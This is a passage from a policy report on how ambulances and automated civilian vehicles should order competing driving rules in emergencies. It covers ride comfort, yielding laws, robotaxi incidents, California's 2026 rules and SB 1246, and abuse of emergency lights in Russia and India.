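| Town centre | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Ring road | 120 | 5 | 0 |

With the ride limit above progress, the ambulance takes the ring road for the baby. It takes the town centre for the bleeding patient, because the routes tie on the ride limit. Only the threshold differs between the two cases. But if the bleeding patient also has a suspected neck injury, the threshold has to be lower, and the routes may then score as they did for the baby. The same ranking would then send a patient who is bleeding to death by the longer route, so progress has to outrank the ride limit for that patient.

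Even for the baby, a strict ranking would accept an hour's detour to avoid one second over the limit. A weighted sum avoids this problem. *Driving Assistance System for Ambulances to Minimise the Vibrations in Patient Cabin* (Aldegheishem, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses one to recommend routes to human drivers. The system sorts roads into three classes by measured vibration. It multiplies travel time by 1 on the smoothest roads, 1.5 on middling roads and 2 on the roughest, then recommends the route with the lowest total.

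| Test | Route | Time (s) | Time on roughest roads (s) | Weighted total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster | 465 | 197 | 744 |
| 1 | Smoother | 493 | 120 | 713 |
| 2 | Faster | 220 | 149 | 394 |
| 2 | Smoother | 262 | 135 | 444.5 |

The system chose the smoother route in the first test, although it took 28 seconds longer. In the second, it chose the faster route because the smoother one would have added 42 seconds and avoided little rough road. Aldegheishem and colleagues set the weights themselves, without clinical data. A weight below about 1.6 for the roughest roads would have changed the first choice, and one above about 5.6 would have changed the second. A hospital could use different weights for a premature baby and a stroke patient, but there is too little evidence on harm from vibration to determine what they should be.

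Partridge and colleagues describe a similar choice on real ambulance journeys between Nottingham and Leicester. The median time was 58 minutes by motorway and 54 minutes by other roads, a difference that could be due to chance. Average vibration differed by only about 4% between the two routes, though it exceeded the adult action level on 3% of motorway journeys and 19% of the others. They consider four extra minutes unlikely to matter clinically, which seems fair for a stable baby. But lights and siren usually save less than four minutes, so an ambulance carrying a patient who needs the siren should probably not take the motorway just because it is smoother.

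### Politeness and predictability

Courtesy also needs to be split, into politeness and predictability. Politeness means not making other people wait or move, for instance by letting a car merge or leaving a gap at a side road. An ambulance in emergency mode can drop most of it, because lights and siren are meant to claim space that other vehicles would have to negotiate for. Predictability means that other people can tell what the vehicle will do next. It may need to rank higher for an ambulance than for a civilian car, because when an ambulance crosses on red or drives on the wrong side of the road, other drivers can no longer use the traffic rules to guess its path.

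Suppose an ambulance comes up behind two queues of cars. If it drives steadily down the middle, everyone has to move over, which is impolite but easy to understand. If it switches between gaps in the left and right queues, it may disturb fewer cars, but the drivers ahead cannot tell which way to move.

NHTSA's *Ground Ambulance Crashes* includes 19 crashes in which investigators recorded factors for the other driver. Three of those drivers failed to yield to the ambulance, two did not hear or see it despite its lights and siren, and another three passed a vehicle that was slowing, pulling over or stopping for it. Drivers who pass in this way may be reacting to the vehicle in front without having noticed the ambulance. The sample is tiny and contains only crashes, so it cannot show how drivers usually react. But it suggests that an ambulance's driving should not depend on everyone nearby knowing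 it is there.

Most people hurt by a misunderstanding are outside the ambulance. NHTSA's *Analysis of Ground Ambulance Crash Data From 2012 to 2018* estimates that ambulance occupants made up only 24.4% of those injured in crashes with lights and siren on. That is a good reason to rank predictability above progress.

To score predictability, a designer could require the ambulance to signal each change of course for a minimum time, say three seconds. An ambulance that indicates and edges towards the centre line for three seconds before overtaking scores zero, and one that pulls out after one second scores two. The rule would also restrain an ADS from flipping between two nearly equal paths, which other drivers would see as weaving. An ADS is more prone to this than a human driver because it recalculates its path many times a second. Avoiding a collision still comes first, so the ambulance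 can swerve without notice if someone steps out.

### Orderings for the two legs

In emergency mode, the split rules give the orderings below. None of them has been through a trial on the road.

| Rank | Response leg | Transport leg, severe bleeding | Transport leg, CPR by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding collisions | Avoiding collisions | Avoiding collisions |
| 2 | Traffic rules that no exemption lifts | Traffic rules that no exemption lifts | Traffic rules that no exemption lifts |
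| 3 | Predictability | Predictability | Predictability |
| 4 | Progress | Progress | Ride limit |
| 5 | Traffic rules that an exemption lifts | Ride limit | Progress |
| 6 | Comfort and politeness | Traffic rules that an exemption lifts | Traffic rules that an exemption lifts |
| 7 | | Comfort and politeness | Comfort and politeness |

Urgency alone cannot determine the order, as cardiac arrest shows. On the way to the patient, every minute matters and nobody is in the back. On the way to hospital, with a paramedic doing compressions by hand, arriving a minute sooner may not justify a minute of poor compressions. During a planned transfer of a fragile baby, the ambulance is not in emergency mode, so all the traffic rules rank above the ride limit, and politeness ranks above progress, as it does for civilian vehicles.

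The software could keep the ride limit in the order on both legs, since it scores zero when nobody is in the back. The same ordering would then work for the response leg and for CPR by hand, and progress would need to move up only for patients like the one with severe bleeding. The threshold would still have to change during a journey. If a patient's heart stops halfway to hospital, the ambulance may need to drive more gently even though the case has become more urgent.

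## What must civilian vehicles do when an ambulance approaches?

An ambulance whose rules rank progress above stopping at red lights can still be blocked by cars queuing in front of it. It needs those cars to make way, so a robotaxi in the queue needs a rule for doing so. Most countries require or advise drivers to make way, but they differ on whether a civilian driver may break another traffic rule to do so, for instance by crossing the stop line at a red light.

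### The duty to make way

| | What other drivers should do | Breaking another rule to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Let the vehicle pass, and pull over and stop if necessary | Obey all traffic signs and avoid mounting the kerb |
| Germany | Clear the way at once for blue light and siren together | No written exception, but practice tolerates creeping over a stop line with care |
| Australia (model rules) | Move out of the vehicle's path as soon as it is safe | The duty applies despite any other road rule |
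| California and New York | Drive to the edge of the road, clear of any junction, and stop | No general exception |
| China | Yield to vehicles on urgent tasks | No exception in the article that creates the duty |

The British entry comes from rule 219 of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users. Ignoring this advice is not an offence in itself, although a court can take it into account. Obstructing an ambulance crew without a reasonable excuse is an offence under a separate 2006 Act, but a driver waiting at a red light clearly has such an excuse. A driver who crosses a red light to let the ambulance pass has no exemption and risks a fine. Entering a bus lane during its operating hours carries a similar risk.

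This caution makes sense because a family car that crosses on red to make way for an ambulance lacks the ambulance's siren and its driver's training for the manoeuvre. Drivers on the crossing road may also be watching the ambulance instead of the car. The argument is partly weaker for an ADS, which can monitor every approach at once and will not panic. But an ADS vehicle still has no siren, so other drivers would not expect it to cross.

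German law gives drivers two duties. Section 38 of the StVO requires everyone to clear the way immediately for a vehicle using blue light and siren together. Section 11 applies before anyone hears a siren. On motorways, and on rural roads with at least two lanes in each direction, drivers must open a corridor as soon as traffic slows to walking pace or stops. Those in the leftmost lane move left and everyone else moves right. An ADS must therefore use the speed of the queue to decide when to open the corridor. This duty also conflicts with any rule that scores a car on how far it strays from the centre of its lane, such as the one in Chang and colleagues' benchmark, so that rule has to rank below the corridor duty in a German traffic jam.

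Australia's model rules come closest to an explicit priority ordering. A driver in the path of an emergency vehicle must move out of the way as soon as it is safe, despite any other road rule. Safety therefore ranks first, making way second, and the remaining traffic rules third. In the United States, drivers must usually pull over to the edge of the road, "clear of any intersection", and stay there until the vehicle has passed. The intersection requirement matters most for an automated car, because a car already in a junction should drive through it before stopping.

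In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, and its Scottish counterpart asked whether developers should program automated vehicles to mount the pavement if necessary, and listed letting an emergency vehicle pass as one possible reason. They also asked whether it would be acceptable for a vehicle never to do so. Human drivers sometimes mount the kerb for an ambulance, although driving on the pavement is an offence in England. The commissions' final report, in 2022, favoured continuing discussion between regulators, developers and road users about how road rules should apply, and they did not settle on a list of permitted breaches.

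The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which grew out of that work, treats a vehicle as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A vehicle can therefore commit an occasional infraction and still meet this definition, but a developer can't tell from it whether crossing a stop line to let an ambulance pass would be acceptable.

### Detection, path and place

To comply with any of these duties, an ADS has to notice the ambulance, predict where it is going, and find somewhere to move.

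Microphones outside the car can pick up a siren earlier than a person inside with the windows closed, but echoes from buildings make its direction uncertain. Cameras can find flashing lights unless another vehicle blocks the view. The two signals also differ in legal effect; in Germany, for example, blue lights alone do not oblige drivers to clear the way. A cautious design could have the car slow down and look for a gap when it detects either signal, but break a traffic rule only when it detects both and has a consistent position for the ambulance. Slowing for a false alarm delays the car by a few seconds, whereas crossing a stop line for one creates a needless risk. Sensors alone cannot establish whether the siren belongs to a genuine ambulance.

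In August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco entered a junction on green and collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. Cruise said the car had detected the siren and recognised the fire engine as soon as it came into view. But the fire engine was in the oncoming lane to get around traffic at a red light, which Cruise said made its path harder to predict. Emergency drivers leave their lane when traffic is blocking it, so software that predicts they will stay in it will fail when other vehicles most need to make way.

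Pulling over can do more harm than staying put if the ADS wrongly predicts which side the ambulance will pass on. Suppose an ambulance behind a robotaxi will pass on either the left or the right. If the robotaxi moves right, it causes no delay to an ambulance passing on the left, but 15 seconds to one passing on the right. If it holds its position, it causes 6 seconds of delay either way. When the ADS is 80% sure that the ambulance will pass on the left, moving right causes an expected delay of 3 seconds (0.2 × 15), so it should move. At 50%, the expected delay from moving rises to 7.5 seconds, so it should hold its position. The break-even point is 60%. An unsure ADS should therefore hold a steady course while it gathers more evidence, but only briefly.

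### Why stopping at once can block the ambulance

When an ADS cannot handle a situation, it usually stops at the roadside or in its lane. Stopping is sensible after a sensor failure, because a stationary car is less likely to hit anything, but it can be the worst response to an ambulance.

On a street with 4.5 metres of clear road between two rows of parked cars, a robotaxi 2 metres wide that pulls up against one row leaves no clearance for an ambulance 2.5 metres wide. If the robotaxi stops, the ambulance is stuck behind it until someone moves it. If it instead drives on for 60 metres at 20 km/h and pulls into a side road, that takes about 11 seconds. The ambulance would have covered the same distance in half the time at 40 km/h, so it loses about 5 seconds.

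The score for making way should therefore be how long the car delays the ambulance. A score based on how quickly the car stops would reward stopping even where it blocks the street, and one based on how far the car moves aside would reward moves that still don't leave the ambulance room to pass. Measuring delay also lets the ADS compare stopping now with stopping later in a better place.

A similar dispute arose in San Francisco three days before the fire engine collision. The city's fire department reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle and later died in hospital. Cruise replied that one car had driven away promptly and the other had left room for the ambulance to pass. The disagreement is partly about whether an ambulance driver could reasonably have used the remaining gap. A car's software should therefore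 leave a gap that is wider than the ambulance and that a driver in a hurry would accept.

### Which rules may give way?

Suppose a robotaxi is first in the queue at a red light and an ambulance comes up behind it. The scores below are invented.

| Path | Safety shortfall (s) | Delay to ambulance (s) | Distance past stop line (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the line | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Creep over the line and pull aside | 0 | 3 | 4 |
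| Drive across the junction | 1.5 | 0 | 30 |

A car waiting at a red light stays where it is if traffic signals rank above making way, as in British advice. If making way ranks above signals, as in the Australian rules, the car moves slowly over the stop line and pulls aside. It doesn't drive across the intersection under either ordering, because safety ranks first.

But late at night, with nothing on the crossing road, driving across might have no safety shortfall. The second order would then send the robotaxi through the junction on red to save the ambulance 3 seconds. The ordering should therefore treat creeping over a stop line and driving through a junction as separate breaches. Where the law permits breaches to make way, a reasonable civilian order would be:

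1. Avoiding collisions.
2. Traffic rules that hold even for an ambulance behind, such as not driving through a junction on red.
3. Making way.
4. Traffic rules that may give way, such as stop lines, bus lanes and solid lane markings.
5. Courtesy to everyone else, then progress and comfort.

In Britain, the third and fourth ranks would swap. The pavement probably belongs in the second rank everywhere, because someone can step out of a doorway hidden from the car's sensors. An allowance of a few seconds on the third rule, like the one for the ambulance's own delay, would also stop the car from crossing a line for a trivial gain.

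The software can keep this order loaded all the time, so a robotaxi doesn't need a separate emergency mode. With no ambulance nearby, every path scores zero on the rule for making way, so that rule has no effect and the car follows its normal order.

### Yielding questions in DriveCombo

Some developers are trying to use language models in driving, which raises the question of whether these models can resolve such conflicts. In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that take both images and text. Their benchmark has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the traffic rules of five countries, and "emergency yielding" is one of its topics. The questions have five levels, ranging from a single rule to cases in which one rule requires what another forbids. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

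The best model, GPT-5 pro, scored 86.9% on the first level and 44.2% on the fifth. Its score on the fifth rose only to 47.4% when it was given a description of the scene instead of images, so most of its errors did not come from misinterpreting the images. Training on the benchmark's own material helped more, raising one small open model's score on the fifth level from 35.0% to 60.2% when combined with step-by-step prompting and access to the rule books. GPT-5 pro's score fell to 34.8% when five rules applied at once. Stronger models have appeared since the test, so these scores are a poor guide to the latest models' abilities. Ma and colleagues do not give a separate score for yielding to emergency vehicles.

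Ma and colleagues use a fixed priority order to determine the correct answer in a conflict: pedestrian safety, emergency vehicles, people directing traffic, traffic lights, signs and road markings. They cite two Chinese legal texts for this order but apply it to questions from every country. Under this order, crossing a red light to make way for an ambulance is correct, which contradicts the British advice. The order also ranks making way above an officer's directions, whereas New York's yielding law exempts drivers whom a police officer directs otherwise. A model could therefore lose marks for correctly applying local rules.

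The priority order would be unsafe as a specification for a car because it has no rule near the top against hitting other vehicles, and "defensive driving" is second from the bottom.

One printed example has an error in its answer key. An ambulance is approaching fast from behind on a congested road, and the options are to pull over and stop immediately (A), hold speed and lane (B), accelerate away (C), or yield only when the ambulance is within five metres (D). The key gives B, but according to the explanation below it, A is correct and B fails to meet the duty to yield. The notes on the question's design also give A as the lawful answer and refer to the siren and flashing lights as clues, but neither appears in the scenario. These clues matter because Article 53 of China's traffic law, cited in the explanation, requires drivers to yield only to vehicles on urgent tasks. Option A is not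 ideal either, since stopping immediately in a congested lane could block the ambulance.

The researchers gave this item as a sample to the model that wrote the questions, so it doesn't prove that the test itself contains the same mistake. Three models had to approve each generated question, and experts then reviewed 5% of the approved questions. Thirty human drivers scored over 98% on a sample of 100 questions from each level, which suggests that most answer keys are correct. The automated check is less reassuring, because all three models scored below 45% on the fifth level when they answered without seeing the key. They may therefore have approved questions whose supplied answers were wrong.

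### Robotaxis and emergency crews

In a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) reported "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews over several months. Some driverless cars had entered active emergency scenes, some had blocked ambulances or fire crews, and some had failed to react to basic warnings such as cones, flares, smoke or flashing lights. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, an engineering term for when a system works as built but its design or performance falls short. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and asked developers to present solutions at meetings by the end of the month.

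Only some of these failures concern an approaching ambulance. A better rule for pulling over would not help a car that drives past cones into a fire scene, because that car has failed to recognise a place to avoid. The letter names no company and gives no counts. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* infers that the details point toward Waymo, which has the largest American robotaxi fleet. That is plausible, but a large fleet would have more incidents than a small one even if its cars behaved better.

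California has had incidents in which many automated cars failed at once. Senator Dave Cortese's office, in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, cites a grass fire in Redwood City in August 2025 and a power outage in San Francisco that December, when about 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. Cortese was promoting his own bill, so his office had a reason to pick the worst cases. Waymo said its cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and the outage produced more requests than its staff could answer promptly. A fallback that works for one car can therefore fail when a whole fleet needs it, and a widespread outage is also likely to keep ambulances busy.

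The evidence shows that robotaxis sometimes block ambulances, but not that they do so more often than human drivers. San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 cases of interference by driverless cars in 2023 by August of that year, and Austin publishes a log of reported incidents, but neither is a count per mile. Crash rates are not a substitute, because a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything. A fair comparison would count blockages per encounter with an emergency vehicle, for both robotaxis and human drivers, because a robotaxi in a city centre meets more ambulances per mile than a commuter on a motorway. Prohn and Herbig's German videos offer a hint about human drivers, since traffic obstructed the emergency vehicle in only about 2% of the right-of-way situations.

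### California's rules of 2026

California has gone furthest in regulating the problem. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations in April 2026, partly to implement a state law of 2024. Section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, contains the main duties, which took effect on 1 July 2026 for vehicles with no human operator on board:

- A remote worker must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.
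- Each car must have a two-way voice link, so that an official standing beside it can reach a remote worker within 30 seconds.
- The remote worker must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- An official may send an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to issue that direction to its fleet.

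The last deadline, two minutes, applies to the company's instruction to its cars, and the statute does not say how soon the last car must leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) could be misread on this point because it describes orders to "clear" cars from emergency zones and adds that any car inside must exit. The DMV first defined the avoidance area as a place where driverless operation was prohibited. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it changed the definition to match the statute after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law.

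These measures suit an emergency scene better than an ambulance on the move. At 50 km/h, an ambulance travels about 400 metres in 30 seconds and almost 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so it will usually reach the robotaxi before anyone answers a call. Lights and siren typically save one to three minutes, and one blocked street can cancel this saving even if the company meets every deadline. The car therefore has to make way without help, with the remote worker as a backup for when it fails.

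Traffic police do part of the enforcement. Since July, they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car commit a moving violation, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). That should include failing to yield to an ambulance. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman points out that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens after the notice. The DMV can take stronger action by restricting a company's fleet size, areas, speeds and operating conditions.

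### Senate Bill 1246

The 2024 law also did not require operators to send someone when a car could not be moved remotely, as Conklin (2026) argued on behalf of California's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, adds that requirement. Most of the new law takes effect on 1 July 2028.

GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) will require companies to dispatch a "local incident technician" immediately after a crash or similar incident, or when an emergency official asks for one. The technician must be able to move the car or have it towed. Companies must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of cars that may need remote help at once and, if the whole fleet fails, must tell local dispatchers where their cars are. Both duties seem well suited to a failure like the one in San Francisco.

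The final law is less strict about response times than earlier versions. One earlier version required technicians to be on the scene within 20 minutes in 90% of cases, according to a legislative analysis (California Senate, 2026). In *No Driver, No Oversight?*, Senator Dave Cortese's office promised an on-site contact within 10 minutes. The signed law sets no such limit, but requires the DMV to adopt guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028.

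The penalties are also a poor fit for ambulances. Cities and counties can seek up to $10,000 per vehicle when a driverless car blocks emergency operations for more than 30 minutes, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Blocking an ambulance for five minutes could be fatal for a patient in cardiac arrest, but it would not reach that threshold. The threshold makes more sense for a car that blocks a fire station or the scene of a long fire.

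Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* argued that an April version of the bill would reset two years of work on the DMV's regulations, which had gone through three rounds of public comment. The final law mostly builds on those regulations, so this objection is now weaker. It would have been stronger against fixed response times, which could require a company to keep staff near every part of its service area.

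The new reporting duties may be the most useful part. Companies must give the DMV quarterly records of obstructions, immobilisations and requests from emergency officials, and the DMV must publish summary statistics for each manufacturer. The April regulations already require companies to report miles travelled, so from 2028 anyone should be able to calculate each company's obstructions per mile, although not per encounter with an ambulance.

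### Texas and Congress

Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, after robotaxis blocked emergency crews there. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), the new rules include licensing, emergency response plans and stronger fleet oversight.

NHTSA's letter is not binding and sets no performance standard. The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in summer 2026, would require a hotline with a 30-second response standard, allow orders keeping driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, and impose civil penalties on companies that do not comply (Mondaq, 2026). Companies would also have to give every emergency agency in their area a guide to handling their vehicles and update it within five days of any material change.

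The bill's most relevant clause for ambulances would give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for how driverless cars support emergency crews. Those standards could include tests of whether a car detects a siren, predicts the ambulance's path and clears the road in time, which a hotline cannot do for the car. The Legal 500 considers the bill unlikely to advance in the current Congress, though lawmakers could add it to a later transport funding bill.

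## Which vehicles should have emergency priority, and how is the claim checked?

A robotaxi that creeps over a stop line for an ambulance is relying on the siren being from a vehicle on an urgent call. A car that always yields to a siren will also yield to a fake one, so false claims of emergency priority become more tempting as more cars yield automatically. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which vehicles may claim priority, and other vehicles and traffic lights need a way to check the claim.

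### Ownership, task and medical need

A law could define eligibility in three ways. Under an ownership test, a vehicle qualifies because of who runs it, such as a city ambulance service. Under a task test, it qualifies because of what it is doing, whoever runs it. Under a medical-need test, it qualifies only if arriving later would probably leave a patient worse off. A public ambulance on its way to a cardiac arrest would qualify under all three tests, but many other vehicles would qualify under only one or two.

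| Vehicle | Ownership (public emergency services only) | Task (emergency work) | Medical need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ambulance, cardiac arrest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private ambulance, planned transfer | No | No | No |
| Van carrying a donor heart | No | Only if the law lists it | Yes, the recipient's |
| Van restocking a hospital's blood supply | No | Only if the law lists it | No |
| Volunteer responder in their own car | No | Yes | Depends on the patient |
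| Police car on routine patrol | Yes | No | No |
| Robotaxi with a passenger in labour | No | No | Possibly |

Ownership is the easiest criterion to check, because a vehicle register lists each vehicle's owner. But it would leave a patient in a private ambulance waiting at red lights because of a contract the patient had no part in, and it would give a patrol car priority all day, even when the car wasn't responding to an emergency.

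Organ and blood vans are hard to classify because the patient is somewhere else. A donor heart stays usable for only about four hours on ice, while a kidney can last a day or more, so a traffic jam that ruins a heart may not harm a kidney. A task test that covers "organ transport" would treat both alike. A similar test for blood deliveries would treat blood for a patient who is bleeding now the same as blood for next week's stock.

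A patient's need is the same whether a volunteer or an ambulance responds, but the volunteer may have less training and a car with no siren. Britain's condition that an NHS ambulance service must have requested the volunteer's help is a sensible safeguard. If the car were automated, its maker would also have to test an emergency priority ordering for a vehicle that spends nearly all its time on ordinary trips.

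Medical need comes closest to the reason for having exemptions, but it is the hardest test to verify from outside the vehicle. It is also too narrow for fire engines and police cars, so a general law would need something like "danger to life or serious harm". A sensible compromise is to use all three tests: registration to determine which vehicles may carry the equipment, the task to determine whether a vehicle may enter emergency mode, and the urgency of the call to determine how much delay justifies breaking a rule.

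### Robotaxi passengers who fall ill

In December 2025, a Waymo passenger in San Francisco gave birth on the way to hospital. *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi* (Har, 2025) reports that the company's support staff noticed "unusual activity" in the car, called the passenger and alerted 911. *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (6abc, 2025) says the car kept driving to the hospital during the call and arrived before the emergency services could reach it. Waymo said this was not the first birth in one of its cars. Neither account mentions speeding or running red lights, so the car seems to have kept the priority of a civilian vehicle.

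A medical-need test might have let the vehicle do more. Humagain and Sinha's concept of an automated car with an emergency mode would allow that too. But robotaxis are poor at telling who is ill. *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. If the remote worker can't tell whether a passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital.

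This many false alarms would not by themselves rule out priority. By the earlier estimate for the transport leg, driving with lights and siren breaks even at 67 time-critical patients per 100,000 runs. If 3% of unresponsive passengers need hospital, priority would break even if one in 45 of those were time-critical. A stronger objection is that the estimate comes from ambulances, which have a siren to warn other drivers and a crew to treat the patient. A robotaxi that crossed on red would surprise everyone at the junction. A passenger whose heart has stopped also needs chest compressions immediately, which a car with no one else aboard cannot provide, so it should stop where an ambulance can reach it quickly. A passenger in labour is usually better off if the car keeps going.

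Someone has to tell these cases apart, and robotaxi companies already have remote staff who could do it. Jalopnik's *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth* says Waymo passengers can reach these staff through a tablet in the car, while Zoox, another robotaxi company, has an emergency call button. Waymo also tells passengers that its cars will pull over, or stop in the road if necessary, when that is safest.

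A robotaxi could get a sick passenger to a hospital a little faster without any exemption from traffic law. A remote worker could rank progress above courtesy but below the law, so that the car takes the fastest lawful route to a suitable hospital and stops letting other cars merge. A passenger who lied about being sick would gain very little, particularly if the car would only go to a hospital.

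### Blue lights as a mark of rank

Eligibility rules also have to withstand pressure from high-status people who want priority without an emergency. In Russia, the blue flashing light, or *migalka*, became a perk of office. The Moscow Times' *'Hundreds' of Undeclared Emergency Lights* reports that the newspaper Vedomosti and its readers found at least 1,123 cars with the lights, although published rules allowed 964. In 2010, motorists began putting blue toy buckets on their car roofs in protest.

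According to The Moscow Times' *President Slashes Number of Cars With Blue Lights*, a senior customs official abused his flashing light to break speed limits on the way to collect a suit from a dry cleaner. A former regional governor's car was in a crash that killed another driver, and police said the car should not have had a light.

In May 2012, President Vladimir Putin cut the number of cars permitted to use flashing lights from 968 to 569, not counting marked emergency vehicles. According to TASS, 67 of these were for officials, 83 for regional governors and the rest for the security agencies. Putin had complained earlier that year that the lights "grow back like mushrooms", and their number has since risen. *Putin Gives Duma More Cars With VIP Flashing Lights* (The Moscow Times, 2016) reported that the Duma, the lower house of parliament, started with eight cars and had 12 by October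 2016. It now has 17. The Supreme Court received five in June 2026, in addition to the 675 permitted elsewhere, according to Kommersant's *Верховному суду разрешили иметь пять машин со спецсигналами*. The total of 680 is about 20% above the 2012 figure but well below the 968 permitted before the cut.

The decree behind these quotas, the President of Russia's *Об упорядочении использования устройств для подачи специальных световых и звуковых сигналов* (2012), sets two tests for who may have lights and sirens. Marked police cars, fire engines and ambulances qualify by their task, which is urgent action to protect life and health. Unmarked cars qualify through a list of state bodies, each with its own quota. The Interior Ministry issues the permits and supervises how drivers use the lights, but it also had a quota of 98 in the May 2024 version. That is an obvious weakness, because the ministry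 is both the main check on the privilege and one of its largest holders.

The list also did not stop everyone outside it from using a flashing light. In January 2017, The Moscow Times' *Rosneft Chief Sechin Still Drives With Flashing Light Despite Putin's Decree* repeated a television channel's report that the head of the state oil company was using one without authorisation. In summer 2025, the Duma approved heavier penalties for drivers who fail to let special vehicles pass, according to Vesti.ru's *Путин разрешил судьям Верховного суда пользоваться автомобилями с мигалкой*.

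In 2017, India changed its law so that permission to use a beacon depended on a vehicle's task rather than on rank. The rules had let central and state governments choose which dignitaries could use a beacon, and the central government alone had authorised more than 20, according to Factly. In April 2017, the finance minister announced that from 1 May no official vehicle would carry a red beacon, without exception, as domain-b's *Ending VIP culture* (2017) reported. The Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Notification No. G.S.R. 423(E)* (2017) deleted the clause on dignitaries. It also moved the power to specify which emergency duties justify multicoloured lights from the states to the central government.

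The checks were fairly thorough on paper. The Government of Puducherry's *Use of Red Lights by high dignitaries* (2017), an order that applies the national rules in one territory, requires drivers to switch the lights off when they are not on the designated duty. The transport department must publish a list of authorised users every year, and each authorised vehicle must display a barcoded sticker with a hologram. The order also shows how a list of permitted tasks can leave gaps. It allows the lights for duties related to fire, law and order, and disasters, but not for ordinary ambulance calls, although it does allow ambulances multi-tone horns.

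Nine years on, officials in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, were using multicoloured lights on their commutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Beacons of entitlement return to Uttar Pradesh roads in a new avatar*. The state transport official responsible for enforcement told the newspaper he knew of no system for issuing the stickers. An unnamed bureaucrat said the transport department was among the worst offenders.

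Elsewhere in India, police do enforce the rules. In a 15-day drive in June 2026, police in the state of Punjab checked about 180,000 vehicles and removed 2,430 flashing lights, 202 horns and 49 sirens, according to The Tribune's *Blatant misuse of hooters by political, religious leaders continues across Punjab*. That is about 1.5 devices per 100 vehicles. However, unnamed sources said that influential people's cars largely escaped enforcement. Free Press Journal's *Traffic Police Removes Unauthorised Hooters, Fines 11 Drivers ₹33k During Four-Hour Drive* (2026) reports that traffic police in the city of Gwalior switched off their phones during a four-hour operation so that nobody could pressure them. They fined 11 drivers, including a politician and a doctor, a total of 33,000 rupees.

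In both countries, practice went beyond the formal rules. Emergency priority in software could spread the same way if a ministry could add its own cars to the list of eligible vehicles. This would be harder to notice because a car's priorities can change without a visible marker such as a roof light.

### Driving profiles that owners choose

A private owner may also want a car that puts more weight on progress. Tesla's "Mad Max" is a setting in Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, Tesla has claimed that the setting offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its "Hurry" profile. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that Tesla first tried the mode in 2018 and withdrew it after public criticism. Some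 drivers reported that the 2025 version could exceed speed limits.

NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in October 2025. Claims Journal (2025) quotes the agency's position that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, NHTSA opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the system, after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes. The agency's position works for driver assistance, but an ADS has no human driver to hold responsible. If a fully automated car had such a profile, whoever designed or selected the profile would be choosing between obeying the law and making progress.

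A profile of this kind could have a similar effect without changing the ranking, by raising the speed at which the speeding rule starts to count or by giving that rule less weight.

Letting owners rank progress above comfort is harmless, because the people in the car bear most of the discomfort. Ranking progress above courtesy is more doubtful, and ranking it above the law shifts risk onto people who gain nothing from it. An ambulance also shifts risk onto others, but for a patient who may die without it. A defender of assertive profiles could argue that most human drivers exceed the limit slightly, and that a car which never does so may provoke dangerous overtaking. If so, the rule should be adjusted for all automated cars on that road, rather than the adjustment being sold to owners in a hurry.

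Traffic rules can reasonably treat classes of vehicle differently. In England and Wales, a lorry over 7.5 tonnes is limited to 50 mph on a single-carriageway road where a car may do 60. The lower limit is based on the lorry's weight, which anyone can check, and drivers would gain nothing by claiming it falsely. Emergency status needs closer supervision because it exempts vehicles from duties, which gives people a reason to claim it falsely.

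### Who switches emergency mode on?

The crew, the dispatcher or the vehicle itself could switch on emergency mode. On the way to the patient, the dispatcher is the natural choice, having already assigned the call its urgency. Once the patient is on board, the natural choice is the crew. The vehicle has the least information, because it can detect that its siren is on but not whether a patient needs it.

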